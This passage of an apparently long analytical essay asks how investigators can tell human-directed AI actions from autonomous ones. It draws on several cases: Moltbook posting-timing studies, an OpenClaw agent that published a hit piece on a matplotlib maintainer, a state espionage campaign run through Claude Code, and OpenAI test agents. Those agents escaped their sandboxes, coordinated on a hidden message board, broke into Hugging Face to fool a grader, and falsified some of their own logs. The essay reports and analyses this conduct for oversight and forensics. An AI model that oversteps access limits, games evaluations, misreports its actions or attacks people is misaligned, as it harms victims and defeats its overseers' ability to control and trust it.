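|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li then searched for the first post or comment on each of six viral themes and checked its author's timing. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline for about two days.

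| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Posts about "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
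| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that the headlines had mostly reported human performances. The hostile posts were also rarer than the coverage implied, making up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown.

But the conclusion about those hostile posts depends on a questionable rule. Li attributed a theme to humans if it fell by more than half after the shutdown, reasoning that people had kept it going. Posts about "my human" fell by almost three quarters, but Li attributed that drop to a disruption to the platform's suggested topics. Without the rule, three of the six themes trace back to irregular accounts, the same number Li gave in the first version of the paper. Identifying a theme's first author is also little evidence of who was behind later posts. Consciousness came up 14,783 times, and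 an owner who prompted the first post may have had nothing to do with the rest.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li mainly used the shutdown to check the method. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect two groups differently. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

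All owners had to reconnect, including those whose agents wrote everything unprompted, so a quick return mostly shows that the owner was paying attention. The paper also contradicts its own inference, since it attributes the high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February to these agents resuming *before* the human operators.

Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Lewis also quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, when the site was down according to those times.

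### Other explanations for the timing

Li acknowledges having no sample of agents known to be prompted or unprompted. Without one, nobody can measure how often each kind posts irregularly, or how strongly irregular timing indicates prompting. In the first version of the paper, Li reported that the timing results agreed with signs of human involvement in the posts' content and in the owners' profiles. In the larger data set, neither was significantly associated with timing.

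The test also depends on one program's schedule, and that schedule changed. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, Moltbook revised its instructions so that agents checked in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, document. Imagine an agent that followed both schedules perfectly and posted every time, leaving 20 gaps of four hours and then 80 gaps of half an hour. Its mean gap is 1.2 hours and the standard deviation is 1.4, so

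coefficient of variation = 1.4 / 1.2 ≈ 1.2

Nobody ever prompted this agent, yet it gets the same score as the erratic one above. The outage has a similar effect. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eleven and a half days, except for one 44-hour break, would score 1.1, and Li mentions no correction for this.

Irregular timing has many mundane causes. Lewis lists replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent may use a service, a laptop shutting down and an owner running out of credit. An agent can also wake up and post nothing. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how its own Moltbook agents were scheduled every 20 minutes and stalled sessions were restarted by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts affected when the agents posted but gave them no instructions about what to write.

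Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their own forty-day data set and found that 99 had irregular timing. The busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, too fast for any human. Their result shows that automated activity can come in bursts, but it doesn't directly refute Li's because they counted comments as well as posts.

Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but people can fake it. Li argues that keeping to four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort, which is true for someone posting by hand. But a person could write a dozen manifestos in an evening and have a short script publish one every four hours, and the coefficient would be close to zero. Random delays would disguise an autonomous agent just as easily. Few people on Moltbook had much reason to use either trick, but someone trying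 to seize power would.

Automated posting doesn't show who set the goal either. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to one person running a script, although the comments varied enough that there may have been several operators. In either case, somebody had set up software to flood the site.

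Lewis counted 6,224 comments from the agent eudaemon_0 in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters posted less than a thousandth of a second apart, too close together for anyone to have typed them by hand. The agent also campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, which alarmed people who imagined machines hiding from humans. But Astral Codex Ten reported that the agent's human user had made the messaging app it preferred, so the campaign also promoted that person's work.

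### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the task was meant to help human newcomers learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

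In the series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh tried to establish who was responsible. He thought it was obvious that an AI had written and uploaded the text. He considered it possible that someone had told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its persona file, but also that the agent had produced the attack without any such instruction.

With a reader's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but an operator could have ordered it to retaliate at the start of the run or partway through, and neither order would appear on GitHub. A plot of activity by time of day was less useful because the agent was often responding to other people,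 so the plot mainly reflected when American users were awake.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described giving the agent broad orders to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, blog about its work and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

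The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After complaints arrived, the only guidance was "you should act more professional". (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".)

The persona file gave the agent a more combative character than these orders suggest. It called the agent "a scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down", "Have strong opinions" and "Champion Free Speech", along with a rule against being "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to retaliate against anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

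It isn't clear who wrote the combative parts of the agent's persona file. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to update it as it learns, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like AI writing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone instructing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cited the speed of the research and writing, the agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks. However, the operator was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward. One reader also suspected that a person was role-playing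 through the agent, because the attack differed so much in tone from its other posts.

The operator's denial is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. The admissions deserve more weight, because "you respond, dont ask me" makes the operator look careless. The agent published a copy of the persona file that matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the two copies are not independent, because the operator ran the agent and could post to the same blog.

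For the 5% scenario, Shambaugh cited Li's study as evidence that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of Moltbook activity. But Li's figure was the share of classified accounts that had irregular timing, and those irregular accounts made up under 10% of all accounts in the data.

The most useful records Shambaugh lacked were the messages between the operator and the agent and the edit history of the persona file. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A reliable way of tracing agents to their owners would have revealed who the operator was, but not what they had told the agent to do.

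### Between a command and an autonomous act

Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the persona file, the agent changed and added to it, and nobody ordered the attack. He thinks how much each contributed matters little, since either way somebody can now produce personal attacks with little effort and without being traced. That seems right from the victim's point of view, but one reader objected that the human's role matters a great deal, because blurring it lets people pass off deliberate harm as an accidental machine error.

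Several kinds of human involvement fall between an order and nothing at all, and each would leave a different record.

| Human involvement | What it would mean in this case | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The operator told the agent to attack Shambaugh | Messages to the agent |
| Approval | The operator saw the draft and let it go out | Messages, or a log of who opened the draft |
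| Combative persona | The operator wrote "Don't stand down" | The earliest copies of the persona file |
| Unsupervised self-editing | The operator let the agent add such lines itself | The file's full edit history |
| Inaction afterwards | The operator kept the agent running for six days | The agent's public activity |

Lemieux and Abouzeid define a machine's deviance as a departure from a rule held by a particular audience, such as its user, its developer or an outsider. In this case the audiences disagree. The attack was plainly unacceptable to matplotlib's maintainers, but it is harder to say which of the operator's instructions it broke, apart from the one about not being an asshole. The operator also seems to have still been able to stop the agent, which went quiet on GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, so the case is a poor example of loss of control. The agent may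 have chosen its target without being told to, but a person decided to leave it online for six days afterwards.

An investigator could test how much the persona file mattered with a *matched control*, a test repeated with one detail changed. On each model the operator had used, the investigator would give the agent the same rejection many times, half with OpenClaw's standard persona file and half with MJ Rathbun's. If attacks were common only with MJ Rathbun's file, that file contributed to them. The operator's responsibility would then depend on who wrote the lines that contributed to the attacks and whether that person could have foreseen the result.

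Someone other than the owner can also direct an agent indirectly. Moltbook agents regularly downloaded and followed a checklist from the site, so the platform could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% after a redesigned checklist discouraged posting merely because some time had passed. General encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step. An investigator reading only the owners' messages would find no order to post less. The researchers could date the changes because a public web archive had kept 41 copies of the platform's instruction files, but nobody outside had kept copies of MJ Rathbun's persona file.

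Someone planning a power grab could use the same indirectness on purpose. A minister might give a department's agents a persona file that emphasizes loyalty and resistance to critics, tell them not to ask before acting, and never issue an order that anyone could later produce in court. Besides the messages, investigators would need dated copies of the persona files and shared instructions, and a list of everyone who could edit them.

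## A state espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

Shambaugh never saw the messages between MJ Rathbun and its operator. In September 2025, Anthropic could read the attackers' messages to Claude in a much more serious case, an espionage campaign, because they were using Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The campaign is the clearest documented case of people directing AI agents that did most of the work themselves.

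The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress that one human operator had managed the equivalent of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

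People also built the software that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the operation.

### Where people approved the next step

In a shorter announcement with the same title as its report, Anthropic estimated that people had intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The full report describes six phases:

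| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Entered each target |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding weaknesses | Wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Using stolen passwords | Tested where each one worked | Authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
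| Collecting data | Searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Wrote up the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

The approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the human's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. That share is weak evidence of who was in charge, since a manager can approve a month of other people's work in ten minutes.

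The operators seem to have actually reviewed Claude's work. Technology Magazine (2026) quotes Klein's examples of what they typed, from "Yes, continue" to "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" They had reason to check, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators used approvals to catch errors as well as to direct the attack, so attackers would have less reason to keep the approvals if models were more reliable.

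### What Anthropic could see and the victims could not

A victim's own records might show network scans, logins with stolen passwords and unusually large database queries, at a pace that suggested automation. Most of the tools were standard open-source ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as its 30. The group stood out for how it used an agent to link the techniques together, which Anthropic could see in the account activity.

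Security companies are getting better at recognising agents from the victim's side. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that autonomous agents leave distinct traces even when they use standard tools. These traces help investigators work out who carried out an attack, but an agent following orders could leave the same traces as one acting alone.

The instructions were Anthropic's strongest evidence of human direction. People named the targets and assigned the tasks, so they had the harmful aim before Claude did anything. If Claude had acted alone, the logs should show a request for something else, such as fixing a bug, followed by an attack that nobody had asked for.

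However, the group used many accounts and divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so no single message contained the whole plan, and someone reading one conversation might have found only a routine security job. Much of the time, the group's software, rather than a person, passed tasks to Claude.

The attackers also falsely told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. This is fairly strong evidence of human direction, because a model that was already trying to break in would not need a cover story. But a model acting alone can also treat its target as one it is allowed to attack, as the Claude models did in the hacking exercises that they described as simulations. An investigator therefore has to find out who introduced the false premise. The users introduced it in GTG-1002's case, whereas nobody in the exercises was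 trying to trick the model into a crime.

The choice of targets is useful evidence mainly to someone who can see all of them. A chemical manufacturer that was attacked would not know that the same group was also attacking government agencies abroad. Anthropic could see the full list and also that people had entered it. If it hadn't known that people entered the targets, the list would have been moderate evidence of human direction at best, since a misaligned system seeking power or information might also choose valuable targets.

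A model that attacks in the course of an ordinary task would more likely target whatever kept it from finishing the task. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that the OpenAI agent behind the Hugging Face intrusion, an attack nobody ordered, did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. But a scattered list of targets doesn't rule out human involvement, because many criminals scan the whole internet and attack any system with weak security. In a suspected power grab, a list made up of one politician's rivals would be more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the politician, an overeager supporter or a model loyal to the politician had drawn it up.

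Pauses for approval are strong evidence that humans were in control if the log shows both the question and a human answer. Claude gave the operators its findings and recommendations before they approved an attack, so they knew what they were approving. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, told the agent to respond without asking. A model acting alone would probably go straight from scanning to theft, or receive approvals from another piece of software. A victim would see only a gap of a few minutes, which could just as easily be Claude writing code.

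The approvals are also easy to miss. Four to six decisions for each of the 30 targets would make 120 to 180 in total, and there were probably fewer because most of the intrusions failed. The campaign made thousands of requests at its peak alone. An investigator who read a random 1% of the log could expect to find one or two approvals at most.

The account histories also showed when the operators worked. Graham testified that they followed the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays. This schedule is quite strong evidence that people were involved, because a model has no reason to take such breaks, although a script could imitate them. If Claude had acted alone, its activity might have started in an account previously used for ordinary work and continued through the night.

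Account histories can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month attacking political organisations using only stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. The hacktivist mixed this traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. An investigator who looked only at the account might think an innocent company had ordered the attacks or lost control of its own agent.

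Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, not any orders the operators received from superiors. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, which would have been a problem if Claude had been the suspect.

### Human direction and Chinese sponsorship

Anthropic made two separate findings, that people directed Claude and that those people worked for the Chinese state. It published different evidence for each.

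The November report supports human direction by describing the targets people entered, the decisions they made and roughly how long those decisions took. It includes no messages or logs that an outsider could check. Its account of how the operators deceived Claude also differs slightly from the one in the shorter announcement. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for security companies, while in the announcement they told Claude that it worked for one. Both versions point to human direction, but the original messages would be needed to settle which is right.

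The report concludes that the Chinese state sponsored the group but gives no reasons. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. In December, Graham told Congress that Anthropic had high confidence in the attribution, citing technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its access.

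The working hours are much better evidence for human direction than for state sponsorship. Private contractors also keep office hours, several other countries share China's time zone, and a foreign group could deliberately work Beijing hours. The infrastructure is harder to fake, but Anthropic did not publish the details.

A later case shows how much the two findings can differ. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an espionage operation against about fifty organisations by Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The operation collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but that doesn't establish that a state ordered it. Anthropic now says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI has given individuals abilities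 that once required a large team.

Security researchers criticised the November report for giving them little they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it had no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that others can look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others it had agreements with, but did not want to make them public. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several later campaigns.

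Network addresses would have helped victims recognise the attack and other companies test the link to China, but they would have been much less useful for showing that people were directing Claude. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, made a more relevant criticism on that point. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often humans had intervened. Anthropic gave only a rough figure for the interventions, "perhaps 4-6".

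Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that espionage was the whole purpose. She told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would probably have built its own system instead of using a closely watched American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted the US government to notice. Even if she is right, people would still have been in charge, and none of these critics suggested that Claude had launched the campaign by itself.

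The finding that humans directed the attack is convenient for Anthropic in one respect, since it makes Claude a misused tool rather than a system that went wrong. But the company also had to admit that attackers fooled its model and used it for up to two weeks before the company detected them. Its detailed account of human approvals also weakens its headline claim that the attack was carried out largely without human intervention. Human direction seems well supported, though outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of the logs. Chinese sponsorship is plausible, but more of the evidence for it remains private.

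### Fewer approvals in 2026

Since then, comparable methods have spread to criminals and lone activists. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. AI carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases it lists for 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 for 2026 (45%). However, only 25 of the 289 attacks ran on their own. The database also includes only what people chose to publish, so more autonomous attacks may be overrepresented because they make better news.

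In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The system, which Google called exploit_agent, watched for security updates to common software, worked out what flaw each update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. The table compares this attack with four campaigns from Anthropic's September report.

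| Campaign | What people did | What ran without them |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Renewal of stolen access tokens and theft from victims' cloud storage |
| GTG-10007, the Changsha operators | Took part in intrusions and used the results | Thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Set broad goals and demanded payment | Nearly all of one theft of over 2,100 sets of login tokens |
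| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Defined the scope of each target | Attacks on web applications |
| exploit_agent, run by Russian-speaking hackers | Built and configured the system | Everything from finding the flaw to breaking in |

Human decisions during an attack seem to be getting rarer, at least in the cases that companies consider notable enough to publish. According to Anthropic, people still tend to choose the targets, review the results and decide how to profit from them. But target selection is becoming less direct, since a system like exploit_agent can attack whoever runs the vulnerable software. Data on the hackers' server did point to French media, entertainment and education websites, though.

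Speed gives attackers another reason to drop human approvals. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes criminals who used a team of agents to complete a mass attack in six hours. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that attackers planted hidden access points on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes. If each approval had taken up to ten minutes, as in GTG-1002's campaign, they would have had time for only one or two. Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents in November, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

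An invented example shows how this weakens the signal. Suppose logs show human approvals in 90% of human-directed attacks, and apparent approvals in 10% of attacks by agents acting alone, because some other software answered their questions. The likelihood ratios are

approvals present: 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of human direction

approvals absent: 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of an agent acting alone

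Now suppose attackers automate more, and only 30% of human-directed attacks still include approvals:

approvals present: 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 in favour of human direction

approvals absent: 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3 in favour of an agent acting alone

Finding a human approval is still useful evidence that people directed the operation. The lack of one used to be a good reason to suspect the AI system, but it is now almost no evidence that the system acted on its own.

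Investigators would then have to look for human decisions before and after the attack by finding out who built the system, who paid for it and who used what it obtained. Google attributed exploit_agent to Russian speakers based on Russian comments in the code, including those in a configuration file that tells the user where to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation". That file is good evidence that somebody meant the system to attack, even though nobody approved the individual intrusions. The system ran partly on models that the hackers could host themselves, and an attacker who used only such models would leave no conversation logs with a developer.

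## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Anthropic could tell that people were directing GTG-1002's attacks because it had their messages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no comparable evidence when AI agents broke into its servers in July 2026. On July 16 it announced the attack without knowing whose agents they were or whether anybody had sent them. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. This is the closest thing so far to a blind test of whether a victim can tell a human attack from an AI system acting without orders, because Hugging Face published its description before the answer was known from OpenAI's records.

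### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, often without internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to May 8, when a training task required an agent to use Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent missing a file for its own task left a note in the same place: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and added their own. By late May they had a working message board and a way onto the internet.

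OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced the scan to a test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were passing messages through Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline, and the next day responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents had a new board within about a day.

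In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capability. The table shows what happened next and combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

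| July 2026 | The agents | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Take over a test application on another company's cloud and find leaked Hugging Face logins | Does not yet know of an attack | Does not know either |
| 11–12 | Break into production servers and gain administrator-level access to several clusters | Has security signals that nobody connects | Still does not know |
| 13 | Lose their access | Shuts the intruders out | Still does not know |
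| 16–17 | Continue inside OpenAI's network | Announces an attack by unidentified AI agents | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe |
| 19 | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Is still investigating | Investigates an alert about its own network |
| 20 | Lose their accounts and message boards | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Connects the two investigations |
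| 21 | | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17, but neither knew yet that OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

### What Hugging Face could infer

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company used its own AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It thought the attacking software was built on an agent designed for security research, but did not know which model the agents used.

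Hugging Face was right about the automation. But it also wrote that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", and suggested that the model was either jailbroken (a commercial model tricked past its safety training) or open-weight (one that anyone can download and modify). Both guesses assume that a person had sought out a model without limits. In fact, a developer had loosened its own models' limits for a test. Hugging Face never claimed to have found a human giving orders, and its guesses were sensible, since nearly every earlier attack of this kind had people behind it. They still show how easily people can take evidence that an AI carried out an attack as evidence that somebody used it to do so.

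Hugging Face did not rank its clues, so the readings below are inferences from what it and others later published.

| Clue | What it seemed to indicate | Why it was not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes | Automation | A person could have launched all of them |
| Rebuilding of tools whenever a sandbox closed | Automation | A good script can do some of this |
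| Software resembling a security-research agent | Automation, and a human owner | The owner need not have ordered this attack |
| Encrypted files with bland, misleading descriptions | A human with something to hide | Agents can produce both unprompted |
| Escalation over a weekend | A human choosing a quiet moment | OpenAI happened to launch more agents on July 10 and 11 |
| Interest in five datasets of hacking-test material | An unusual thief | A rival developer might also want test answers |

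The volume of activity proves less than it seems to. Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours:

17,600 / 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour, or 2.7 a minute

A few people working shifts with scripts could keep that up. How the intruders adapted is better evidence. According to Hugging Face's timeline of July 27, they changed channels when blocked, returned to earlier leads and rebuilt their tools each time a sandbox started from scratch. Their technique is almost no help, because the intrusion followed what Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls "a classic attack pattern", and Hugging Face thought a capable human could have used the same flaws.

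Some of the victim's first impressions also look different in hindsight. The disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that someone was trying to mislead the defenders. The later timeline describes thousands of failed attempts, and some of the supposed decoys may have been among them. That timeline also refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents had taken part.

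### The records that settled it

On July 20, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings matched on three points. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had been using, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

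The two matching credentials might have been weak evidence by themselves. The agents had collected 14 Hugging Face logins from a public dataset, and if the two came from there, an unrelated thief could have found them too. The hostname is much more specific, but Hugging Face may have had it for days without recognising what it was. Some of the agents' earlier requests had come from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face's systems had rejected them as bots. But an OpenAI address would also be consistent with a criminal misusing one of OpenAI's products, and one of Hugging Face's two guesses was close to that.

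These matches showed whose agents they were, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had told them to attack. To find that out, investigators needed the original instructions and the agents' transcripts, which only OpenAI had. Each agent's instructions were to use one particular flaw in one particular program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Nobody had mentioned attacking Hugging Face. By July 27, after OpenAI had contributed to its investigation, Hugging Face had written that "No human directed the individual steps" (reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*).

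### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders check part of its account. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

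The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They could not run the main model themselves, and the agreement did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or how well OpenAI had responded. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

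By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

The agents had something like a chain of command. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators' redacted form of its name), sent out hundreds of assignments. Of thirty agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own test, and agents told one another to hold, proceed or stop. The approvals came from other agents, whereas people approved the important steps in GTG-1002's campaign. Anyone who intercepted only a few of the agents' messages might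 still have concluded that a person was in charge.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that were more or less complete, some of which overlapped with the first set. They then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

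This is a good check against a company that withholds whole batches of incriminating records. It is a weaker check for a single human instruction. The board held about 63,000 text messages, so even 5% would be

63,000 × 0.05 = 3,150 messages

and for most of the period nothing prevented one participant from posting under another's name. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, but a signature of that kind shows only that the same sender is writing again, and the sender could be a person. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI posted on the board, and the investigators could follow the attack from one agent's discovery to the next. In a suspected power grab, though, it would be worth tracing every message that changed the agents' course, since one would be enough.

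The investigators also had more material than anyone could read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by accident. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work because it looked like hacking. The company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead.

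Agents had also falsified some of the records of their own actions, in what appear to have been small tests affecting about 7% of the transcripts. Even an honest operator's log is therefore not independent evidence of what an agent did. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, but agents with the same ability might also fake a log entry recording a human order, so a guilty executive could claim that a genuine entry was faked. Investigators need copies that neither the agent nor the suspect could alter. A few existed in this case by luck, because the security company HiddenLayer (2026) had automatically catalogued two public repositories that the agents used to pass data.

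### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face thought the agents had come to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own", according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its statement of July 21. This explanation fits the customer content the agents accessed, which was limited to five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

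Wijk and colleagues instead concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, and two days before the break-in, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning traces that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag.

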